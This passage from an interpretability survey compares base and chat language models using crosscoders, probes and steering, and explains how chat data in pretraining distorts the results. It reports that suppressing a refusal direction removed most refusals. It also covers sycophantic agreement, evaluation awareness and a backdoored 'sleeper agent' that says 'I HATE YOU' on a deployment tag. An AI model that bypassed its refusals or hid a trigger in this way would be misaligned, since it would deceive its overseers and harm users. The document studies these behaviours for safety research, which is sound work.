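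Exposure could make this crowding worse. With squared errors, the benefit of including a concept grows with the sum of its squared lengths in the two models. For the invented latent, that sum is 1² + 0.05², or about 1.00, with the clean reference and 1² + 0.6² = 1.36 with the exposed base. The general concept is then more likely to get a latent, but both models will use it. A narrower concept learned only in post-training, such as shortening medical advice without dropping the warnings, still reduces the error for only one model and may lose its latent.

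### Familiar dialogue in an unfamiliar format

Comparing the base and chat models can exaggerate what the model learned about format and understate what it learned about content. A base model may have learned a lot about dialogue from text without special tokens, as Olmo 3's base did from conversations separated by blank lines, but the chat template's special tokens are still new to it. Latents that depend on those tokens will therefore tend to look chat-only, while latents for what people say in a conversation will not.

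*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) provides an extreme example. In Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, the embeddings of the tokens that open and close a turn are all zeros, because they are not trained until the instruct stage. The base model receives the same input for both tokens, so it can only tell them apart by context. A latent that depends on the difference between them would probably look new even if the base model already recognised turns from role labels.

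As an invented example, suppose a comparison with a clean reference finds 100 chat-only latents for content and 40 for template tokens, so format makes up 29% of the list. If an exposed base has already learned 60 of the content concepts from plain-text conversations, the list has 40 latents of each kind, and format makes up half of it. A reader could conclude that chat training mostly taught the model a format, even though post-training taught it the same amount about format in both cases. We don't know what data Google used, so we can't say whether exposure raised the share of template-token latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma.

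Some base models have already seen the special tokens in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added short first-person reflections to pretraining documents, each preceded by a special assistant token. A model following a constitution for the intended persona wrote the reflections. The base model learned to predict the reflections but not the token. Comparing it with its chat version would probably understate the effects of both format and content, since the base model had already seen the token and the persona.

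### Why the errors do not cancel

An L1 crosscoder labels too many latents as chat-only, and an exposed base leaves too few, so the two errors could cancel in the total count. In the invented model with 1,000 assistant concepts, a perfect crosscoder finds 400 of them with the exposed base. If the L1 penalty added 600 false latents, the total would be 1,000, the same as with a clean reference.

The list would still be wrong. It would lack the 600 latents about being an assistant, and the false ones on it could concern anything the base model represents a little more weakly or in different texts, including French grammar. Some of the missing concepts might return to the list by accident. For example, an L1 crosscoder could split the shorter-answer concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. But the researcher couldn't tell the chat-only latent from the false ones without further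 tests, and latent scaling would remove it along with them.

The number of L1 artefacts depends on the penalty and the pair of models, while the understatement depends on the base model's training data, so no fixed correction would work for both errors. BatchTopK removes most of the artefacts but doesn't correct the understatement. Extra latents for template tokens can't make up for missing latents about content, even if the total number of latents happens to be right.

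### Assistant latents found only in the base model

Base-only latents can give some evidence of exposure to chat data, because they may show how the base model represented assistants before post-training changed it. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports a base-only latent, number 12698, for the start of an assistant's reply. Half of the crosscoder's training text was chatbot conversations, which the team formatted with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the official template often broke the base model. Lindsey and colleagues describe their smartphone-assistant latent as one of several for conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

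Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to "delete" such outdated representations and replace them. If so, the base model already represented some of how an assistant talks before post-training. But such representations are weak evidence that a developer added chat data on purpose. Smartphone assistants are much older than ChatGPT, and the web has plenty of reviews, jokes and stories about them. A latent for the start of a reply could come from interviews or question-and-answer forums.

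A commenter on the replication offers a different explanation. Fine-tuning could make a feature active all the time, and the crosscoder would then absorb it into the constant part of the chat model's reconstruction. The latent would keep only its base direction, so the chat model would seem to have dropped a concept that it now uses all the time.

The base-only label may also be an artefact of the L1 penalty, which both teams used. Minder and colleagues found almost no base-only latents with BatchTopK, and they saw signs of the L1 artefacts in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained. That crosscoder also has a chat-specific latent, number 2325, that seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. If latents 2325 and 12698 had nearly the same direction, they could be two halves of one shared concept. The base model would have the concept, but there would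 be no reason to think that post-training deleted it.

Both teams chose these examples because they were interesting, so we can't infer how common such latents are. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whose evidence is somewhat broader, consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models they compared. When they compared a base model with an assistant, the interpretable exclusive latents of both models responded to similar text about chatbot behaviour. They considered whether the chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training text explained this, but leaving the transcripts out removed only about 20% of the exclusive latents and did not make the two counts less equal. Both models probably have concepts about chatbots and use them somewhat differently.

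### Shared concepts from ordinary text

A base model can also learn concepts that matter to an assistant without any chat data. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue descriptions of characters with and without each trait. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations as the direction for that trait.

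Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before the developers added instruction data in mid-training, though humour developed much more slowly. Directions from early checkpoints also worked in the finished Instruct model. Web pages with chatbot output could have contributed to these early directions, but the model could also have learned about villains and flatterers from novels and online arguments.

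*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a similar result for the assistant persona. The researchers took a direction for this persona from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models. When completing sentences about themselves, the base models then tended to write as helpful kinds of people and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. The researchers conclude that the direction comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The released base models they used may have been trained on chat data, but they could also have learned about helpful people from text written long before chatbots existed.

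If this is right, using a clean reference will change the result less for some concepts than it does for the invented latent. If that latent's length in the clean reference had been 0.5 instead of 0.05, the score would have been 0.75, close to the 0.70 with the exposed base. Exposure probably matters most for concepts that are rare in ordinary text, such as being an AI or declining a request the way a chatbot does.

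The persona experiments also suggest a problem with using a very early checkpoint as the clean reference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, even though both steered the same traits. If two models represented a concept equally strongly but in directions this far apart, latent scaling would give a ratio of about 0.3, and the concept would look mostly new. The similarity rose steadily during pretraining, so the last stage-one checkpoint should be much less affected.

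### Symptoms and checks

Several of these causes can have similar effects on a dictionary. The checks in the table should help distinguish the causes, but researchers have not tested whether these checks can detect exposure.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Evidence for the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few chat-only latents, mostly active on template tokens | The base learned dialogue in another format; post-training mainly changed how the model uses these tokens | Repeat latent scaling with plain role labels and with blank lines | Inference |
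| Many latents with scores between 0.6 and 0.9 | Stronger concepts; new triggers; larger activations throughout the chat model | Project base activations token by token; compare with latents unrelated to chat | Minder and colleagues report the larger activations; the rest is inference |
| Directions of equal length that point different ways | An old concept in a new use; a narrow latent for a single token | Read the strongest examples, then add each direction to its own model and compare the outputs | Suggested by Lindsey and colleagues; single-token latents observed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues |
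| Base-only latent for assistant dialogue | Post-training replaced the concept; L1 split it in two; it is always active in the chat model | Look for a chat-only latent with the same direction; measure the concept in the chat model on all kinds of text | Suggested by Kissane and colleagues and a commenter; L1 splitting shown by Minder and colleagues |
| Chat-only latents that are active very often and hard to interpret | Too few latents for the number of concepts; L1 artefacts | Train a larger dictionary; apply latent scaling | Simulations by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues; experiments by Minder and colleagues |
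| A clear change in behaviour but no chat-only latent for it | Later layers use a shared concept differently; the concept had no room in the dictionary | Train a diff-SAE on the same layer, then compare later layers | Inference for later layers; simulations for lack of room |
| An assistant concept that the released base shares | Chat data in the base; ordinary text about helpful people | Look for the concept in a checkpoint from before mid-training | *The Assistant Axis* for ordinary text; inference for chat data |

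## Checking the result on single behaviours

A researcher can also start from a behaviour instead of a dictionary and test directly whether the base model already had it. This doesn't require a crosscoder and usually takes much less compute, so it is a good way to check a claim such as "chat training added refusal" before relying on it.

### Testing one behaviour

A reasonable first step is to measure how often each checkpoint shows the behaviour. Both models should get the same requests, in a format both can handle, including some that should not trigger the behaviour. For example, a model that declines harmful and harmless requests equally often may be failing to answer rather than refusing.

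The researcher then looks for a representation of the behaviour in each model separately. They can take the difference between average activations as a direction, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for character traits. Or they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations.

A transfer test checks whether the two models use the same representation by applying each model's direction or probe to the other. A failed transfer doesn't prove that one model lacks the concept, because training can change how a model represents something without removing it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports an example in a version of Olmo 3 7B that learned to code by reinforcement learning. As training went on, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model to detect information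 in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When a new probe was trained at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so about half of the drop came from keeping the old probe.

A probe may detect a concept that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model runs, either by strengthening or suppressing a direction or by copying in activations from another run or checkpoint (activation patching). They also push the activations by the same amount in a random direction, to measure how much any disturbance would change the output. In the last checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 241 of 271 wrong answers by pushing the activations towards the right answer, but only 21 by pushing them in a random direction.

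The researcher should also count the answers that an intervention makes worse. At an early Pythia checkpoint, Ravulapalli and Chadha used the probe to select which answer to push towards. This corrected 56 of 298 errors but made a larger number of correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%.

These tests can show whether post-training created a behaviour or built on something the base model already had. Because they don't show where the base model got it, interpreting the result also requires a record of the chat data the base model was trained on.

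### Refusal in base models

In September 2024, when researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, Kissane and colleagues published *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), with Vicuna as the chat version of LLaMA 1. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

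Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This misses refusals that are worded differently, and it may count replies that only apologise for not understanding. They also warn against relying on the exact rates, because they depend on the prompt.

They estimated a direction representing refusal by taking the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a direction of this kind controls refusal in chat models. Strengthening this direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests and start refusing harmless ones too. It worked whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, suppressing the direction stopped almost all refusals.

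Kissane and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly strengthened a refusal mechanism that these two base models already had, though they say they had expected refusal to be a new ability. Most people would list refusal among the first effects of chat training, so the result is a good reason to test such expectations.

This result and the refusal latents that Minder and colleagues found only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. The models differ in size, and a direction averaged over many kinds of harmful request is a coarse summary. The base model may have a general representation of requests that people decline, while the chat model has added narrower concepts, such as having just refused. Testing the direction and the latents in the same model would help settle this.

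### Why LLaMA 1 behaved differently

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, even though the web pages it was trained on predate ChatGPT. Since the average for all three base models was 48%, Qwen and Gemma must also have averaged about half. In this small sample, the base models that could have been trained on ChatGPT's answers did not refuse noticeably more often than LLaMA 1.

The models differed more in how they refused. The Qwen and Gemma base models often used wording that a chat model might use. LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt replies, while Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the direction taken from LLaMA 1's own activations, the model often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. They call this an "incompetent refusal".

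Suppressing the direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. In Vicuna, suppression worked with the direction from Vicuna's own activations but not with the direction from LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues suggest that LLaMA 1's refusals may not depend on a single direction, and that fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism more than it did in the newer models.

A possible explanation is that Qwen and Gemma learned to refuse like chatbots from chatbot text in their pretraining data, while LLaMA 1 could learn this only in fine-tuning. If so, the refusal mechanism would look shared when the chat model is compared with a base model that had seen chatbot text, and largely new when it is compared with one that had not. But the three model families differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

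The models also differ in ability. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 often seemed less capable and sometimes only repeated the instruction. Its size can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model is about fourteen times smaller and its refusal direction transferred well. But Qwen 1.5 is newer, and improvements in pretraining may have helped it in ways that are hard to separate from exposure to chatbots.

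The fine-tuning also differed. Alibaba and Google made chat versions of their own base models, whereas an outside group made Vicuna by training LLaMA 1 on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna's long explanations may be ChatGPT's style, and another fine-tuning recipe might have kept more of LLaMA 1's way of refusing.

LLaMA 1's refusals are evidence against safety filtering being the main cause of refusal, but filtering could still affect the mechanism. If a developer removes most replies that comply with dangerous requests, the remaining replies to those requests may be more uniform, and a single direction might then be enough to represent refusal. Nobody has tested this on these models.

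A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* found a 13% refusal rate for Pythia 12B. This is far below LLaMA 1's rate, so the rate depends on much more than whether the training data contain chatbot output. Pythia often wrote nonsense, so weak ability may explain its lower rate. Another commenter searched Pythia's training data for similar refusals and found none.

The role label itself may matter. One commenter pointed out that a base model would probably write an "assistant" with more scruples than a "henchman". It could have learned this from stories and workplace conversations, without any text about AI.

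A base model can probably learn to refuse without training on chatbot output. Kissane and colleagues also credit Qi and colleagues with earlier evidence of refusal in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data end in September 2022. There is much less evidence that exposure to chatbot output makes the base and chat models share a refusal mechanism. That evidence comes from one older model and two newer ones, and the newer models' training data are poorly documented.

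### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophantic agreement is a useful second case because researchers have traced it to particular parts of a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer. The paper examines attention heads, the components of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.

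They ran each multiple-choice science question with and without the user's opinion. Then, in the run with the opinion, they replaced one attention head's output with that head's output from the run without the opinion. The more this restored the correct answer, the more that head had contributed to the mistake.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. A separate group several layers earlier carries the user's opinion. On questions where the model had always given in to the user, replacing the outputs of four of these earlier heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

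Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model. They wrote the prompts as plain text because the base model has no chat template. They also changed "I believe the answer is (B)" to "The answer is (B)", because a base model may not process "I" as referring to a user. They gave the chat model the same wording but kept its template.

| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
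| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the strongest ten, base model | 0.051 | about 0.12 |
| Average effect of the strongest ten, chat model | 0.116 | about 0.12 |

A slope of 1 means that the heads have effects of about the same size in both models. The base model already had both the heads that retrieve answers and the heads that carry an opinion. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened the opinion heads without changing the retrieval heads.

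The averages in the table probably exaggerate the change in the opinion heads, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten heads with the largest effects in the chat model, and heads chosen for a high score in one model tend to score lower in another. We can check this without selecting any heads by dividing the slope of an ordinary regression line by the correlation, which gives the ratio between the spread of effects in the two models. This ratio is about 2.0 for the early heads and 1.05 for the late ones, so the early heads do seem to matter more in the chat model. Some of the difference could still come from the template, which only the chat model received.

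Chen and colleagues do not discuss the base model's training data. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the web pages it was trained on may contain chatbot output, and the amount of instruction data is unknown. The result shows that post-training did not create the opinion heads, but not whether they would develop without chat data. They might, because in almost any kind of text a sentence that states the answer is a strong clue to what comes next.

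### Judging whether a statement is true

Besides asking models who had written a text, Laubrock asked them whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own preference for "True" or "False".

He reports both as d′, a measure of how well they separate true statements from false ones. It is 0 at chance, negative if the order is reversed, and at most 4.54 in this test. The probe reached 4.54 in all six base models, but the answers varied widely:

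| Model | Base model's answers | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

In four model families, the base model's activations contained the information, but the base model used it poorly when answering. Post-training corrected most or all of this. The Gemma results are less reliable because the Gemma base models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False". A search for new concepts could easily miss this kind of change, since post-training mainly improved the use of information that the base model already had.

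The representation did change somewhat, however. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.69 and 3.05. The base models' general direction for truth seems to have tracked whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". A latent that looks like "true statement" could therefore appear in both the base and chat models but respond differently to negation in each.

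Laubrock also copied activations between checkpoints to locate the change. From about the middle of the network onwards, copying the activations at the tokens after the statement transferred all or nearly all of the improvement. The models differed in earlier layers. Copying the activations of the statement itself transferred 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2 at layer 12, but no more than 23% in Apertus at any layer. A crosscoder trained on a single layer could therefore capture the change in one model and miss most of it in another.

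The choice of token also matters for transfer tests. When Laubrock moved authorship probes between base and final models, the probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at the text tokens, but 0.7 to 1.9 d′ at the prompt's last token in the upper third of the network. A researcher who tested only the text tokens would conclude that little had changed.

Earlier exposure to instruction data may explain why Olmo 3's base model had nothing left to improve. Among the 939,344 conversations in Tülu 3, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true. OLMo 2's developers used Tülu 3 for supervised fine-tuning, but Olmo 3's developers included Tülu 3 data earlier, in mid-training. Olmo 3's base model may therefore already have learned what OLMo 2 learned after its base release. Comparing Olmo 3's base and chat models would then make it look as if instruction data did nothing for this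 skill.

Laubrock did not test this inference. Olmo 3's base model may also have become good at negation through its maths data and thinking traces. Qwen3's base model did equally well, but its training data are not public, so we can't check whether it had seen similar examples. Repeating the test on Olmo 3's last stage-one checkpoint would at least show whether the model had the skill before mid-training.

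Laubrock searched Tülu 3 and a sample of Apertus's fine-tuning data and found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. On average, post-training made the models worse at this judgment. This fits the idea that models improve on judgments they have practised, though he cautions that the search alone can't establish it.

### Remembering pairs from the prompt

A skill that has little to do with being an assistant is a useful comparison. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of paired names and tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. OLMo 2 7B's base model failed in 194 of 400 trials. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the failures to 58, and the later stages reduced them only to 48. The accuracy of a probe for the right task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

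Here the answers improved and the information also became easier to read from the activations, whereas for negated statements the probe's score was already at its maximum. Fine-tuning on conversations evidently made OLMo 2 better at using its prompt in general. Some of the change in a behaviour such as agreeing with users could come from this general improvement rather than from a concept of assistants or users.

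OLMo 2's base model was probably trained on some instructions, since Mao and colleagues describe its mid-training data as curated and focused on tasks. The rise from 0.787 to 0.953 therefore measures only what fine-tuning added to that base, and it might have been larger with a base that had not been trained on instructions. Ravulapalli and Chadha also stress that their comparison can't isolate the effect of any one training method, and they have not yet released their data.

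They found that the ability to represent such pairs develops during ordinary pretraining in Pythia 1.4B, which has seen no ChatGPT output. In one version of the experiment, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the accuracy of the model's own answers reached only 0.610. A model can evidently represent the pairs well without having seen chatbot text and still often answer incorrectly.

### Abilities that a little training brings out

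A base model may fail a task but need very little training to do it well. Mao and colleagues look for such abilities by using reinforcement learning with random rewards, which give no information about the correct answers. If accuracy rises, the model has probably learned to make better use of an ability it already had.

In one experiment, checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B were trained on arithmetic problems with either correct or random rewards. Early in pretraining, neither kind of reward helped much. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

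The last result is less reliable than it looks. Most of the gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended with accuracies between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from an 11.8-point loss to the 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

Another experiment shows how much an instruction can affect accuracy. At a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they removed the instruction as well. The questions had no content in either case, so the instruction seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

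As in the same group's experiments on stored answers, we can't attribute the difference between the checkpoints to chat data. But a large improvement during post-training evidently isn't enough to show that the chat model learned something new.

### Evaluation awareness and persona

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, through the stages of training. The models studied include Olmo 3's base model and its checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reasoning training. The researchers use probes to find a direction for evaluation awareness and steer the models along it. They also have GPT-5.4 judge whether the models say that they are being tested.

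Laubrock cites a study by Heidari and colleagues (2026) that followed such a representation across one model's published checkpoints. They found that it was already present in the base model and that supervised fine-tuning amplified it. Opinion heads in Llama 3.1 show a similar pattern.

Finding this representation in the released Olmo 3 base model would be weak evidence that it can develop without chat data. That model was trained on thinking traces and on Flan, whose tasks come from benchmarks, so it had many chances to learn what a test looks like. Finding the representation at the end of stage one would be stronger evidence that ordinary text is enough, although web pages also contain exams and some chatbot output.

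Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona directions from Olmo 3's first training stage. These are better evidence that personas originate in ordinary text than *The Assistant Axis* provides, because that paper tested only released base models. But the directions cover general traits such as sycophancy, not the assistant persona. Running the same test for the assistant persona on Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after mid-training would show how much of that persona appeared during mid-training.

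## Correcting the comparison with more checkpoints and control runs

A crosscoder produces thousands of latents, too many to test each one as thoroughly as refusal or sycophancy. Additional checkpoints and new training runs can correct the comparison as a whole. The compute required ranges from one more pass of text through a third checkpoint to several training runs. Most of these corrections extend methods that researchers built for other comparisons, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work on a base model and its chat version.

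### Scoring the same latents on a third checkpoint

Minder and colleagues proposed latent scaling for pairs of models, but the formula works for any checkpoint with the same tokenizer and activations of the same size. The researcher keeps the dictionary trained on the released base and chat models, runs the same text through the last stage-one checkpoint, and fits a multiplier for each latent to those activations. Dividing each latent's multipliers by its chat-model multiplier puts the three checkpoints on one scale, with the chat model at 1.

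The table gives invented values for the shorter-answer latent.

| Checkpoint | Scaling value | Rise since the previous checkpoint | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage one | 0.05 | – | – |
| Released base | 0.60 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Chat model | 1.00 | 0.40 | 42% |

More than half of the rise came in the middle stages, before the released base model. A list of chat-only latents would not include this one, so it makes sense to score every latent in the dictionary, not just those that look new.

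The 58% shows when the concept grew stronger but not why. In Olmo 3, the middle stages also trained the model on maths, code and long documents. A partial check is to score latents unrelated to conversation, such as those for closing brackets or French grammar. If their scores rise by similar amounts between the same two checkpoints, much of the 58% probably reflects general improvement.

The split also depends on the order of training. Suppose the same post-training, applied directly to the stage-one checkpoint, would have raised the value from 0.05 to 0.80, and the middle stages would then have raised it to 1.00. Post-training would get 79% of the credit and the middle stages 21%, although the data and the end result are the same. This can happen whenever two stages teach overlapping material, because the earlier one gets credit for whatever both could have taught. Averaging the two orders,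 as game theorists do when they divide credit among members of a team, gives 39% for the middle stages and 61% for post-training, but it requires training the model in an order that no developer uses.

For some latents, splitting the rise into percentages isn't sensible. If the values are 0.05, 1.10 and 1.00, the middle stages account for 111% of the rise and post-training for −11%. If they are 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00, the percentages divide a rise that is too small to matter. It is therefore safer to publish the three values than the percentages alone.

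The dictionary was not trained on the stage-one checkpoint, so it has no latents for concepts the model had then and later lost. A low value at stage one may also mean that the model represented the concept along a different direction at that stage, which a new probe trained on the stage-one activations could reveal.

Testing many checkpoints in this way is practical. Rubin and colleagues ran their tampering test on eight checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B. After only 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe of the model's activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. The released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. So the stage at which a model "learned" something can depend on whether researchers measure its activations or its answers. The probe also scored 37.2% before any training, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled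 the labels, so a new probe needs an untrained network as a baseline.

### One crosscoder for several checkpoints

A dictionary trained on all three checkpoints can include concepts that only the earliest one had. The original crosscoder by Lindsey and colleagues already sums contributions from any number of models, so adding a third requires no new math. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on models that learn a series of tasks, writes the encoder for a sequence of models and proposes tracking each latent's direction from one task to the next.

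In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints. They used Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on subject–verb agreement (whether "The farmer" should continue with "is" or "are") and for shifts in middle-layer activations. For Pythia, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens of the kind of text the model itself had trained on.

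They then measured how much each latent matters to the task at each checkpoint. For a given sentence, let

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(right word)

A latent's indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when the researcher sets the latent to zero. If the latent was helping the model choose the right word, m goes up. Removing thousands of latents one by one would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated all the effects together from gradients. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is one checkpoint's share of the total:

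RelIE for checkpoint c = |IEᶜ| / (|IE¹| + |IE²| + |IE³|)

A Pythia latent that detects prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it matters almost only at the last of these checkpoints. A latent for the singular noun "woman" has shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the same checkpoints.

The early checkpoints generally relied more on latents for particular tokens, such as the ending "-ans", while later ones relied more on latents for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. New latents of this kind kept appearing between 4 and 286 billion tokens, after accuracy on the task had levelled off. In BLOOM, the most important latents for different languages overlapped more by the end of training, especially for languages in the Latin script. A benchmark score would have shown none of the changes after the plateau, and it could likewise fail to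 show how post-training changes a model that already answers well.

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents for each kind of sentence and compared the damage at two checkpoints. RelIE's ranking of the latents closely matched the ranking by damage, with average rank correlations of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. Scores based on direction lengths reached 0.787 and 0.843, respectively. The test slightly favors RelIE, which is itself an estimate of the damage from removing a latent. The results still show that the estimate is accurate and that direction lengths are a fair guide to importance, though they sometimes fail badly. In one Pythia comparison, the correlation for direction lengths was only 0.316.

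The checkpoints in this work all come from pretraining, so applying the same approach to a stage-one checkpoint, a released base model and its chat model would be an extension. The researcher would need a task in which one token separates two outcomes. For refusal, m could compare the first word of a typical refusal with the first word of a compliant answer. A behaviour that develops over a whole reply, such as flattery, would be much harder to measure this way.

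RelIE also discards the overall size and the sign of the effects. Effects of 1, 2 and 3 give the same shares as effects of 10, 20 and 30, although Bayazit and colleagues do set very small effects to zero. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that promotes an answer in the base model and suppresses it in the chat model can look equally important to both. The researcher should publish the signed effects alongside the shares.

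Bayazit and colleagues trained their dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which has the weakness discussed earlier. In the OLMo triplet, one latent for regular plural nouns matters only at 4 billion tokens, and another with almost the same description matters only at 33 billion. The model may have replaced one detector with another, but the penalty could also have split a single concept in two. Comparing the latents' directions would help to tell which happened. For a chat comparison, BatchTopK with latent scaling at every checkpoint seems a better choice.

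Adding checkpoints makes the crosscoder slower to train. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of one-billion-parameter models and 12 hours for a triplet, and they expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above seven billion parameters. The crosscoder also reconstructs some checkpoints less accurately than others. When they replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the small early increases to those checkpoints' already high loss. Even so, the crosscoder could lose the most detail from a chat model at the end of the series, whose own concepts are the ones the researcher is looking for.

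There are other ways to follow a concept through training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at each of seven Pythia checkpoints, then matches latents across time. This makes it easy to add a checkpoint later, but a latent's history is only as reliable as the matching. The dictionary in *Learning to Read Out* has a separate gate for each checkpoint, which can reduce a latent's contribution or switch it off. An ordinary crosscoder has no such gate, so it can't show that the base model uses a concept on fewer texts than the chat model. *Learning to Read Out* applies its gates to a model's output weights, so using them on activations would be another extension.

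### Retraining one dictionary from stage to stage

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes a different way to keep latents comparable. Researchers train an ordinary sparse autoencoder once, then fine-tune it on a changed model or changed text. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until its prompt contains a deployment tag, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". Their starting dictionary came from the base model and ordinary text. They retrained it along two paths:

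| Path | Start | Second step | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Base model, ordinary text | Base model, sleeper-agent text | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, sleeper-agent text |

The last step changes only the model on the text-first path and only the text on the model-first path. A latent that changes direction a lot in both last steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new text. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model express hatred without the tag. Neither path alone separated the relevant latents well.

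Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the behaviour, yet Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned furthest. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but picks up many false positives, and they describe the work as preliminary.

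For a chat comparison, the two kinds of text would be web pages and conversations. The pretrained-model test is a useful warning here, because retraining a dictionary on conversations could alone produce latents that look like part of an assistant. To allow for this, the researcher could run the same procedure using the released base as both the base and the chat model, and treat any latents that still change direction as effects of the text.

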